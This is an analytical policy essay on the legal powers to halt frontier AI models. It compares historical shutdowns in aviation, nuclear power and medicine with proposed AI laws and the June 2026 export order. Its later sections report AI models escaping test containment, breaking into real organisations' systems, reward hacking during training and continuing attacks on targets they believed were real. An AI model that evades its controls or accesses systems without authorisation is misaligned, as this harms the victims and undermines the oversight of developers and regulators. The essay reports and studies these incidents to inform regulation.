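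An export usually involves sending something abroad, but the regulations also cover a "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. An engineer in California who gives secret chip designs to a foreign colleague may need a licence even though the designs never leave the building.

Neither definition obviously fits a model that runs on its developer's servers. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay there when a user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer.

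Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was plausible but depended on what the department was trying to control. The department could most easily justify controlling the weights, but ordinary users never receive those. Restricting the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, who might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The department could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

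Access to the running model is the hardest thing to treat as an export. The regulations have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on its legal basis. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality and identified no such use. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

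The Harvard Law Review essay's main objection concerns the word "release". In 2016 the department had explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable users don't see the weights or the source code. The essay concludes that if using Fable is not a release, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners living in the United States.

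The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. If that risk doesn't turn a program into a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

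These arguments are strong, but judges often give the government more latitude when it invokes national security, so the order might have survived in court.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the main American sanctions law protects from control.

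Legion dropped the case after access returned, its law firm reports in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so the government can still claim the power to control that use as one.

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it. It had reason to prefer negotiating, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government could restrict its next model too.

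Legion could still have pressed for a ruling, since the D.C. Circuit decided the foreign airlines' DC-10 case long after that ban ended. But a customer that has its service back gains little from paying lawyers to settle a legal principle, so the government could impose several short halts like this one without a court ruling on any of them.

### The White House review framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. A White House official said they had finished it by the 1 August deadline. The text was still not public on 6 August, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

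Without the text, nobody outside the discussions could tell what finding would count against a model, who would make it or how a developer could challenge it. A voluntary review cannot stop a release by itself, but a developer that declined to take part would know that the Commerce Department could send another letter. It might feel it had as little choice as Chubu Electric did over Hamaoka.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

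The European Union already has a statutory power to halt AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may test a model to check whether the developer has complied or to investigate serious risks, including after a warning from an independent scientific panel.

The Commission may ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where it considers this "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make any changes the developer offers binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

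The Commission can use this power against one developer at a time, and only for the European market. The power resembles the European airspace closures of 2019, which did not need American agreement. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can halt a release but probably not a training run in California. It also could not easily stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally.

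### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to build, and to companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

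The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds. One is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

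These last three require no harm, so the secretary could act early if, for example, a system had hidden something from its monitor. But the emergency power still requires an incident, so the secretary could not act on a forecast alone. FAA officials could have done so in December 2018, when their staff predicted more 737 MAX crashes. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in a passage on the technical controls companies should maintain.

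According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and an OpenAI model's escape from a test that summer. The bill's wording makes this doubtful, because the Fable bypass involved people tricking a model, with no reported harm, and Amazon's experiment might count as the kind of structured testing the bill excludes.

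It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the OpenAI escape. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Supporters could answer that the test was no longer controlled once the model got out. But the bill covers companies that offer the technology to others, so a developer could still argue that the secretary has no power over a model it has kept to itself.

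A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't require the secretary to say what would end it, so companies would have no exit condition, as Anthropic had none in June.

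The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer whose system earned more than that could in theory pay the fine and keep it running, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that lawmakers should require monitoring instead, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The June episode partly supports this, since Anthropic needed only hours to turn off two models. But the government struggled to find a law that let it order the shutdown, and the bill would help with that even if every developer already has a working switch.

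### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give a similar power to the Commerce secretary. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The secretary could restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of such a model, so the power is broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

The secretary would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model escaping human control, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or providing help with certain weapons that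 isn't otherwise publicly available.

In urgent cases the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It would expire after 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

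If this had been the law in June, the argument about weaker models would have been central to the case. If GPT-5.5 could give anyone the same help, the secretary would have struggled to show that Fable offered something not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic would have presented its evidence at a hearing rather than in a blog post. The whole affair would also have fitted within the 45 days of a provisional order.

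The evidence for a halt could also come from a more neutral source than Amazon. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. These verifiers would assess risks from internal use as well as from released models, and would have 72 hours to tell the secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the developers would choose and presumably pay their verifiers, so the bill asks for annual reports on the verifiers' independence.

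The FRONTIER Act would be the only law a federal official could use to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would then find it harder to use export law as it did in June, though it might say it was acting on other national security grounds.

As with the AI Kill Switch Act, the power applies to individual developers, and neither bill has an equivalent of the airworthiness directive. To stop several models, the secretary would need a separate finding for each. That would be harder than halting the gene therapy trials was for the FDA in 2003, because those trials shared a method.

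The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. California, New York and Illinois have laws on these subjects. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws if they protect people better than the federal law. The revised bill text had not appeared by late November.

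### Prospects in Congress

In September the Senate blocked another bill, by Republican John Kennedy, that would have required developers to build in an emergency shutdown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair. Lieu wanted to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins in January 2027, but in late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Before the elections, Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties have worked together.

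### A pause for every developer

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these proposals that would halt the whole industry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September as forthcoming legislation. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. It would also permanently ban superintelligent AI.

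The law itself would start the pause, so officials would not need to find that any particular model was dangerous. Germany's nuclear phase-out law worked the same way and held up better in court than the emergency orders before it.

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* could cause trouble. According to their summary, it includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, it might cover models already on sale. Developers would want to know exactly where the line was, because the proposed penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

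Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't describe a way to appeal or set a deadline for the new agency to be ready. The end of the pause would depend on the government finishing its own work, as in the 2014 pause on pathogen research, but officials would first have to create a cabinet department.

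## How the cases compare: triggers, first movers, pressure and exit

Twelve halts between 1975 and 2025 began from hours to months after the events that prompted them and lasted from a few days to many years.

| Halt | Trigger | Time to halt | First mover | Legal instrument | Scope | Duration | Exit condition at the start | Did later evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pipes, US, 1975 | Cracks in one pipe | 2 days | NRC | Inspection bulletin | About 23 boiling-water reactors | Perhaps 10 days each | Inspect the welds | Not at first, but similar cracks appeared by 1983 |
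| Earthquake calculations, US, 1979 | Error in a computer program | 5 days after the NRC understood it | NRC | Orders to licence holders | 5 reactors | Into the summer for some | Recalculate and repair | The error was real, the benefit doubtful |
| DC-10, 1979 | Crash, 273 killed | 12 days | FAA | Suspension of type certificate | 138 US aircraft, then foreign ones | 37 days | Meet certification standards | Largely |
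| Gene therapy, US, 2003 | Second leukaemia case | 25 days | German regulator, after the first case | Clinical holds | 27 trials, plus 3 already stopped | Months, varying by trial | Answer the FDA's questions | Yes |
| Volcanic ash, Europe, 2010 | Ash forecast | Hours | British air traffic control | Refusal of clearance | Most flights in northern Europe | Over 5 days in Britain | No ash | Partly: the limit had no measured basis |
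| Deepwater drilling, US, 2010 | Blowout, 11 killed | 38 days | Interior Department | Suspension orders | 33 wells | 4½ months, with a gap | End date only | Arguable |
| Oldest reactors, Germany, 2011 | Fukushima accident | 3 days to announcement | Federal government | State orders under nuclear law | 7 reactors | 3 months, then permanent | End date and a review | Mostly not |
| All reactors, Japan, from 2011 | Fukushima accident | 8 weeks to first request, 14 months to last shutdown | Prime minister | Request, then lack of local consent | Every reactor | Years | No lasting standard until 2013 | Perhaps for Hamaoka, doubtful for the rest |
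| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures | About a day | Two Japanese airlines | Emergency directive | All 787s | Over 3 months | Show the batteries are safe | Yes, though nobody found the cause |
| Pathogen research, US, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | About 4 months | White House | Funding pause | 21 projects, 10 later exempt | 38 months | Government writes a new policy | Unknown |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash, 157 killed | 1 day in China, 3 in the US | Two airlines, then China | Emergency orders and airspace bans | 387 aircraft | 20 months in the US | None | Yes |
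| MD-11, 2025 | Crash, 15 killed | 4 days | Boeing and UPS | Airworthiness directive | MD-11s, then related types | 6 months | Approved repair, not yet devised | Probably |

Later evidence best supports the halts in which the stopped aircraft or trials used the same part or method that had failed. The evidence is weakest for shutting down the German reactors and most of the Japanese ones, which had little in common with Fukushima Daiichi beyond being nuclear plants.

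### Halts without deaths

Only four of these halts followed deaths in an accident with the halted technology. Two more followed the Fukushima meltdowns, where most of the deaths came from the evacuation. The NRC closed reactors in 1975, March 1979 and 1983 without any accident. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the 1983 closures came after the NRC's head of reactor regulation warned that unchecked corrosion could cause a "major leak" and then a meltdown.

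The legal burden may explain part of the difference. The NRC can act when a reactor falls short of its licence, and the FDA can act when a trial lacks safety information. The FAA has to find something wrong with an aircraft type, and a crash often reveals the problem. But it grounded the 787 after a battery burned and the MAX 9 after a hole opened in the fuselage, without a crash in either case.

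A regulator that stops a technology before anyone is hurt has no victims to point to when people complain about the cost. Devanney argues that the March 1979 shutdown of five nuclear plants cost Americans at least $350 million to guard against an earthquake that might never come. That figure looks high, because the NRC estimated the cost at $1.4 million a day for four of the plants, and at that rate the total would take about eight months to reach. But the complaint has lasted for decades, whereas few people now say the 737 MAX grounding was too expensive.

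### Home regulators

The idea that the home regulator moves last comes almost entirely from the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded that plane after 51 other countries' regulators had acted, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Why was the FAA so late to deplane from Boeing's 737 Max?* (2019). In 1979, however, the FAA suspended the DC-10 promptly and kept its ban longer than the Europeans did. Foreign authorities largely followed its lead on the 787 in 2013, according to the same newspaper's *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019). The FAA was also quick to ground the MAX 9 and the MD-11.

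The NRC and the FDA moved first at home, but no foreign regulator could have closed an American reactor or trial before them, whereas any country could close its airspace to the MAX. Regulators abroad could act on the same evidence about gene therapy as the FDA, and Germany recommended a broader halt to trials four months before the FDA's holds of January 2003.

The MAX differed from the other cases because the FAA had already considered the fault and let the aircraft fly. Grounding it in March 2019 meant admitting that this decision had been wrong. *Aerospace America* reported that Stephen Dickson, who had since become head of the FAA, defended the decision to let it fly at a congressional hearing that December, saying the agency had thought its emergency directive was enough. He also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. In later written answers, quoted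 in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, he acknowledged that the agency had known a faulty sensor had activated MCAS.

A regulator may therefore be slowest to halt something it has recently cleared. The DC-10 case supports this too. The FAA relied on its own inspections to oppose a judge's grounding order, and gave in only when it learned that aircraft with cracks had passed those inspections.

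### Second accidents

The 787, gene therapy and 737 MAX halts all came after a second similar event. The 1975 pipe inspections probably did too. A week before the NRC issued its bulletin about Dresden, its chairman asked staff for a briefing as soon as possible because of a crack at Monticello, another General Electric reactor. In his memo, *Cracks in Four-Inch Bypass Lines* (Anders, 1975), he wrote that the new commission had not yet reviewed the situation at other General Electric plants.

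One crash is usually weak evidence of a shared fault, because sound aircraft sometimes crash too. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new type has a deadly design fault, and that such a fault would make an early crash 30 times as likely. After one crash, the probability of a fault is about 3% (odds of 30 to 999). A second crash is equally strong evidence, but it does far more to change the decision because it raises the probability to about 47% (odds of 900 to 999).

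A single failure can be enough evidence of a design fault if it would hardly ever happen to a sound design. If a fault made the failure 1,000 times as likely, one such failure would raise the chance that the design is faulty from 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. An engine falling off a wing is closer to this kind of event, which helps explain why the FAA grounded the MD-11 after one crash. The Lion Air crash was arguably of this kind too, since the FAA soon knew that the plane's software, which was installed on every MAX, had responded to a false reading.

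The 2010 drilling and 2011 nuclear halts also followed single accidents, but here officials acted because another accident on that scale would have been intolerable. They had little evidence that other rigs or reactors were about to fail.

### Rivals and resistance

In theory, operators should accept a halt more readily when it also binds their rivals, because those rivals can't then take their customers. The bird flu researchers' voluntary pause fits this theory. It was planned for 60 days but lasted far longer, perhaps because competing laboratories had joined.

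Otherwise the evidence is thin. European airlines pressed for an end to the ash closure even though it had also grounded their competitors. The first company to sue over the deepwater drilling moratorium ran supply ships for deepwater rigs, so an industry-wide halt was the worst kind for its business. But Chubu Electric closed Hamaoka even though nobody had asked other utilities to close their plants.

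McDonnell Douglas appealed against the DC-10 suspension, which bound the airlines' rivals but left other aircraft makers free to go on selling. Its appeal is therefore not another exception.

The share of a company's business that has stopped seems to matter more. The 737 MAX was a small part of American Airlines' operations, as the MD-11 was of UPS's. It also helps if someone else might pay for the losses. Norwegian, a low-cost airline already short of money, accepted the MAX grounding, but its chief executive promised to "send the bill to those who produce this aircraft", according to The Points Guy.

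### Exit conditions and duration

Several of the longest halts began without a condition operators could meet. Japan's shutdown and the 2014 pause on pathogen research both lasted for years, and the 737 MAX grounding was the longest of any jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020). By contrast, the FAA set a condition for the DC-10 on the first day and lifted the suspension in 37 days. Airlines began flying the MAX 9 again after about three weeks, once they had an approved way to inspect it.

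This doesn't prove that stating an exit condition shortens a halt. An authority can state one at the start if it already understands the fault, and a fault that is easy to understand is usually quicker to fix. The MD-11 directive had an exit condition from the start, but nobody knew what repair would satisfy it, and the aircraft stayed grounded for six months. An end date is no substitute for a condition, since the shutdown of Germany's seven reactors had one and they never restarted.

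*The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a comparative study of legal powers to halt things, describes a grounding as a designed sequence that runs from detection to a conditional return to service. It adds that neither the MAX nor the 787 had to wait for accident investigators to finish. That fits how the MAX grounding ended but not how it began, since the FAA ordered it "pending further investigation".

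A halt will probably last longer if the government, rather than the industry, has to do the work needed to end it. Airlines could inspect the MAX 9's door plugs themselves, but Japan's utilities and American pathogen researchers had to wait for their governments to write new rules. Requiring separate approval for each restart can add to the delay. Deepwater drilling permits in the Gulf of Mexico fell by about 71%, according to research that Perez cites, although stricter safety requirements account for some of that drop.

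Pressure from airlines and stranded travellers shortened the ash closure, whereas the pathogen pause cost a few laboratories their grants and most people never noticed it. Financial cost alone doesn't determine how long a shutdown lasts, though, since most of Japan's reactors stayed shut despite the extra spending on fuel. All electricity customers shared that cost, while a governor who allowed a restart would have taken the blame for an accident.

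### Why one halt leads to another

A regulator deciding whether to order a halt has to weigh the harm the halt would do against the blame it would face for a later accident, adjusted for how likely an accident is. When another authority halts first, the potential blame for inaction grows, because the public will ask why this regulator ignored a warning that its neighbours took seriously. The harm from halting also often shrinks, because an aircraft that other countries have banned has fewer places to fly.

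Suppose a regulator considers a crash it could have prevented 50 times as bad as a needless halt. It should ground the aircraft if the chance of a crash is above 2%. If a neighbouring country's halt doubles the blame the regulator would face for a crash and makes a needless halt half as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5%, even though the regulator has learned nothing new about the aircraft. During the 737 MAX crisis, an industry source told The Points Guy that if regulators let the plane fly and a similar crash followed, "utter mayhem would ensue".

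Regulators may also follow one another because they treat an earlier halt as evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the simplest form of economists' model of this. Applied to aircraft, the model assumes that regulators decide in turn whether to ground a type that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each has private evidence that is right with probability p, which is more than half, and sees what earlier regulators did but not why.

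If the first regulator grounds an aircraft type, the second can infer that the first one's evidence pointed to a fault. The second also grounds it if its own evidence agrees. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and it chooses at random. When both have grounded the type, the third should do the same whatever its own evidence suggests, and so should every regulator after it. This is called an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence.

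If p is 0.7, two groundings raise the chance of a fault from 50% to about 75%. A third regulator with contrary evidence would still put the chance at about 57%, so it grounds the aircraft either way. Others therefore can't infer its evidence from its decision, and the public estimate stays at 75% however many more regulators follow. Cascades in this model are wrong about 25% of the time. If 11 regulators instead shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

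The 51 countries that grounded the MAX before the United States therefore didn't all decide independently, but they weren't all copying China either. Some European regulators still supported the FAA on Tuesday morning and changed their minds within hours, partly because of new satellite data, according to the Los Angeles Times. India looks more like a follower, since on Monday it only required MAX pilots to have 1,000 hours' experience, and it grounded the aircraft on Tuesday night as other countries were doing so.

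AIN's *Max Grounding Raises Questions about Int'l Cooperation* criticized China and others for acting with little analysis, or at least little transparency about their reasons. The criticism about transparency is stronger, because other regulators learn little from even a correct halt if the authority doesn't share its evidence.

### The vaccine suspensions of March 2021

Imitation is easier to see in Europe's suspensions of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. Denmark and Romania stopped using it on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots. France, Germany, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March, according to *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 EU countries had suspended it by 16 March.

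Germany's own authorities had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than normally expected (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022, *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had looked at clots of all kinds and found them no more common in vaccinated people than in the general population.

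Italy seems to have had less evidence to act on. Days earlier, its prime minister, Mario Draghi, had reassured people there was no clear evidence against the vaccine. After Germany's decision, other governments feared that voters would punish them for seeming less cautious, according to *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*. The German authorities published their explanation on 16 March, a day after Italy also suspended the vaccine, though they may have shared it privately earlier.

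In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, cascades are fragile because followers are never very sure of their choice and a little public evidence can change it. On 18 March the EMA announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. France, Germany, Italy and Romania resumed using it the next day, but Denmark never did.

In April the EMA listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect, so Germany's alarm had been justified. It is more doubtful whether the other countries were right to copy the suspension. Pugh and colleagues point out that people also die when vaccination is delayed. In one week that March, Covid appeared on the death certificates of 53 people in England and Wales aged 55 to 59, the age group then being offered vaccines in England. Airline passengers can usually take another aircraft when one model is grounded, but vaccines were scarce. Britain kept using AstraZeneca's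 vaccine and later offered younger adults an alternative, which reduced the risk without stopping the programme.

A halt is most informative when whoever calls for it publishes new evidence or acts against their own interest. Boeing's advice in 2025 to stop flying its own MD-11s was therefore a stronger warning than another country's ban would have been. Cascades in aviation may also become more informative as regulators rely less on the FAA. A year after the MAX grounding, Claims Journal (2020) reported that regulators had lost some confidence in one another's work. Regulators that check for themselves will disagree more often, but their agreement will be stronger evidence.

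### Halts that officials refused

Halts that officials considered and refused are much harder to find than famous halts, unless a disaster follows. The public learned of the FAA's December 2018 forecast because a second MAX crashed and Congress investigated. If Boeing had fixed the software before another accident, hardly anyone outside the agency would have heard of the forecast.

Relying on famous cases can be misleading. Suppose officials consider 100 halts, order 10 and refuse 90, and disaster follows two of the refusals. A historian who relies on famous cases will find the 10 halts and the two disasters, so it will look as if officials usually act and refusing always ends badly. In fact, officials refused nine times in ten, and only about 2% of the refusals led to disaster. The real proportions are unknown, so even a dozen well-documented halts cannot show how often regulators act in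 time.

Some known refusals to order a shutdown have not led to disaster. The NRC kept American reactors running after Fukushima, and in 2002, after a corroded reactor lid was found at Davis-Besse, it asked nearly 70 plants for safety reports but did not close them. But these decisions are well known because they followed an accident or near-accident.

Research on regulation after disasters has the same problem. The book *Policy Shock* compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, ranging from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to the reorganisation of government bodies. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which regulation typically did change, because they wanted to know how it changes rather than whether it does. They suggest that US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and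 Sandy may have changed little, and that the American acid rain programme of 1990 arose without a crisis.

A fairer test would start from warnings or accidents and count how many led to a halt. Perez tried this with 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no halt in about 80%, though such a collection omits unreported harm. For aviation, the best starting point would be the FAA's internal risk reviews, including those after which the aircraft kept flying and did not crash.

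## What carries over to a pause in frontier AI, and what does not

Days before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for FAA-style regulation of frontier AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model built with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a model's release if the testers found unacceptable risks.

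The power would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so binding rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He thought this changed when Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed how much frontier models could threaten computer security. The volcanic ash limit, which was not based on measured harm, supports his caution about early rules.

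Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A rich developer can pay for tests more easily than a new one, but the same is true of aircraft makers.

The comparison with aviation works best for testing before release. An earlier Lawfare article on AI regulation noted that the FAA approves a new aircraft before it flies, while other rules cover pilots and maintenance. The comparison works less well for halts. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the release of one model, much as the FAA can refuse to certify one aircraft type, but it would not stop training or halt a whole class of models. He expected that stronger measures would be needed if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.

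### The break-ins of summer 2026

In 2026 models from four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July an internal research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many copies of the model were working as agents, looking for answers to their test problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

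OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August and told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like other companies' models. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

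No authority halted all developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work, as airlines have often done after an accident involving one of their own aircraft. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review began. Both kept selling their released models.

Officials probably held back largely because the harm was limited. The worst of Anthropic's first three cases exposed a database with several hundred rows. American officials also had no clear power to stop a company's internal tests. But the FAA grounded the 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody, and by that standard similar failures at four developers would have justified at least a brief stop to this kind of testing. In an August letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing,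 containment and disclosure, and warned that "we cannot wait for a more consequential incident".

### What the four developers had in common

Every 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, whereas AI developers train their models separately. The causes of the break-ins by those models also seemed at first to differ between developers. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors had left an internet connection open at Anthropic and Meta, while OpenAI's model had exploited an unknown flaw to get online.

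One fault in testing affected several developers. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that an outside company, Irregular, had run the Google test, and that the same security problems had led to incidents with other developers' models. Similarly, the reactors that the NRC closed in March 1979 came from three manufacturers but relied on one engineering firm's computer program. Halting Irregular's tests would have covered several developers without affecting anyone's products, but it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test.

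The developers' training methods may also share a fault. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. If the model can get a high score by cheating, training may teach it to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had increasingly rewarded complex cheating.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the resulting model broke out of a simulated test and attacked simulated outside companies. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that a flaw in Anthropic's training could produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's model. It doesn't show how common the flaw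 is in ordinary training, because Anthropic chose tasks it already knew to be faulty. However, in a review that spring, Anthropic had flagged over 10% of the tasks it was using, for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

Models can behave differently even when one company trains them by similar methods. In Anthropic's cases, an older model kept attacking after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, while the newest one stopped. A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI found that adding those it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. So a model that is dangerous when tested without safeguards can be much safer as a product, which isn't true of an aircraft with a faulty sensor.

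For these reasons, a halt to all tests of capable agents without safeguards would have fitted the evidence better than a halt to all frontier models. The FDA made a similar distinction in 2003, when it stopped trials that modified stem cells and let trials using mature cells continue.

### Evidence that the developer holds

People usually learn of an airliner crash within hours, and investigators can collect the wreckage. The AI break-ins were much less visible. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Google's cases became public about four months after they happened. But Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

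Developers can miss warnings too. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance. They let hacking tests resume, and the Hugging Face break-in followed within days. Anthropic overlooked a fourth case when it first searched its records. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no more cases.

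These numbers can't yet serve the purpose for AI that accident statistics serve for aviation. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but many of the other runs may not have had an open internet connection, so the figure doesn't indicate how often a model will break into a real system when it has the chance.

Outside investigators also need the developer's cooperation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, is investigating Anthropic's incidents under a contract that gives it wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic says the contract initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need Boeing's consent to investigate a crash. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, said companies' voluntary reports were not enough and wanted incident reporting to be mandatory.

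European law already requires some reporting, but it is less clear whether the requirement covers break-ins like these. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it should, because the purpose of reporting is to tell governments what developers know. The argument relies partly on documents that don't bind companies or courts.

Evidence from an AI incident can be better in one respect than evidence from a plane crash. Developers often have a record of each action a model took, along with its written reasoning, and can run the same model again with one detail changed. Anthropic is doing this to learn whether its models had worked out that their targets were real. Investigators of the Ethiopian Airlines crash could not repeat the flight with the same crew to learn what would have saved them.

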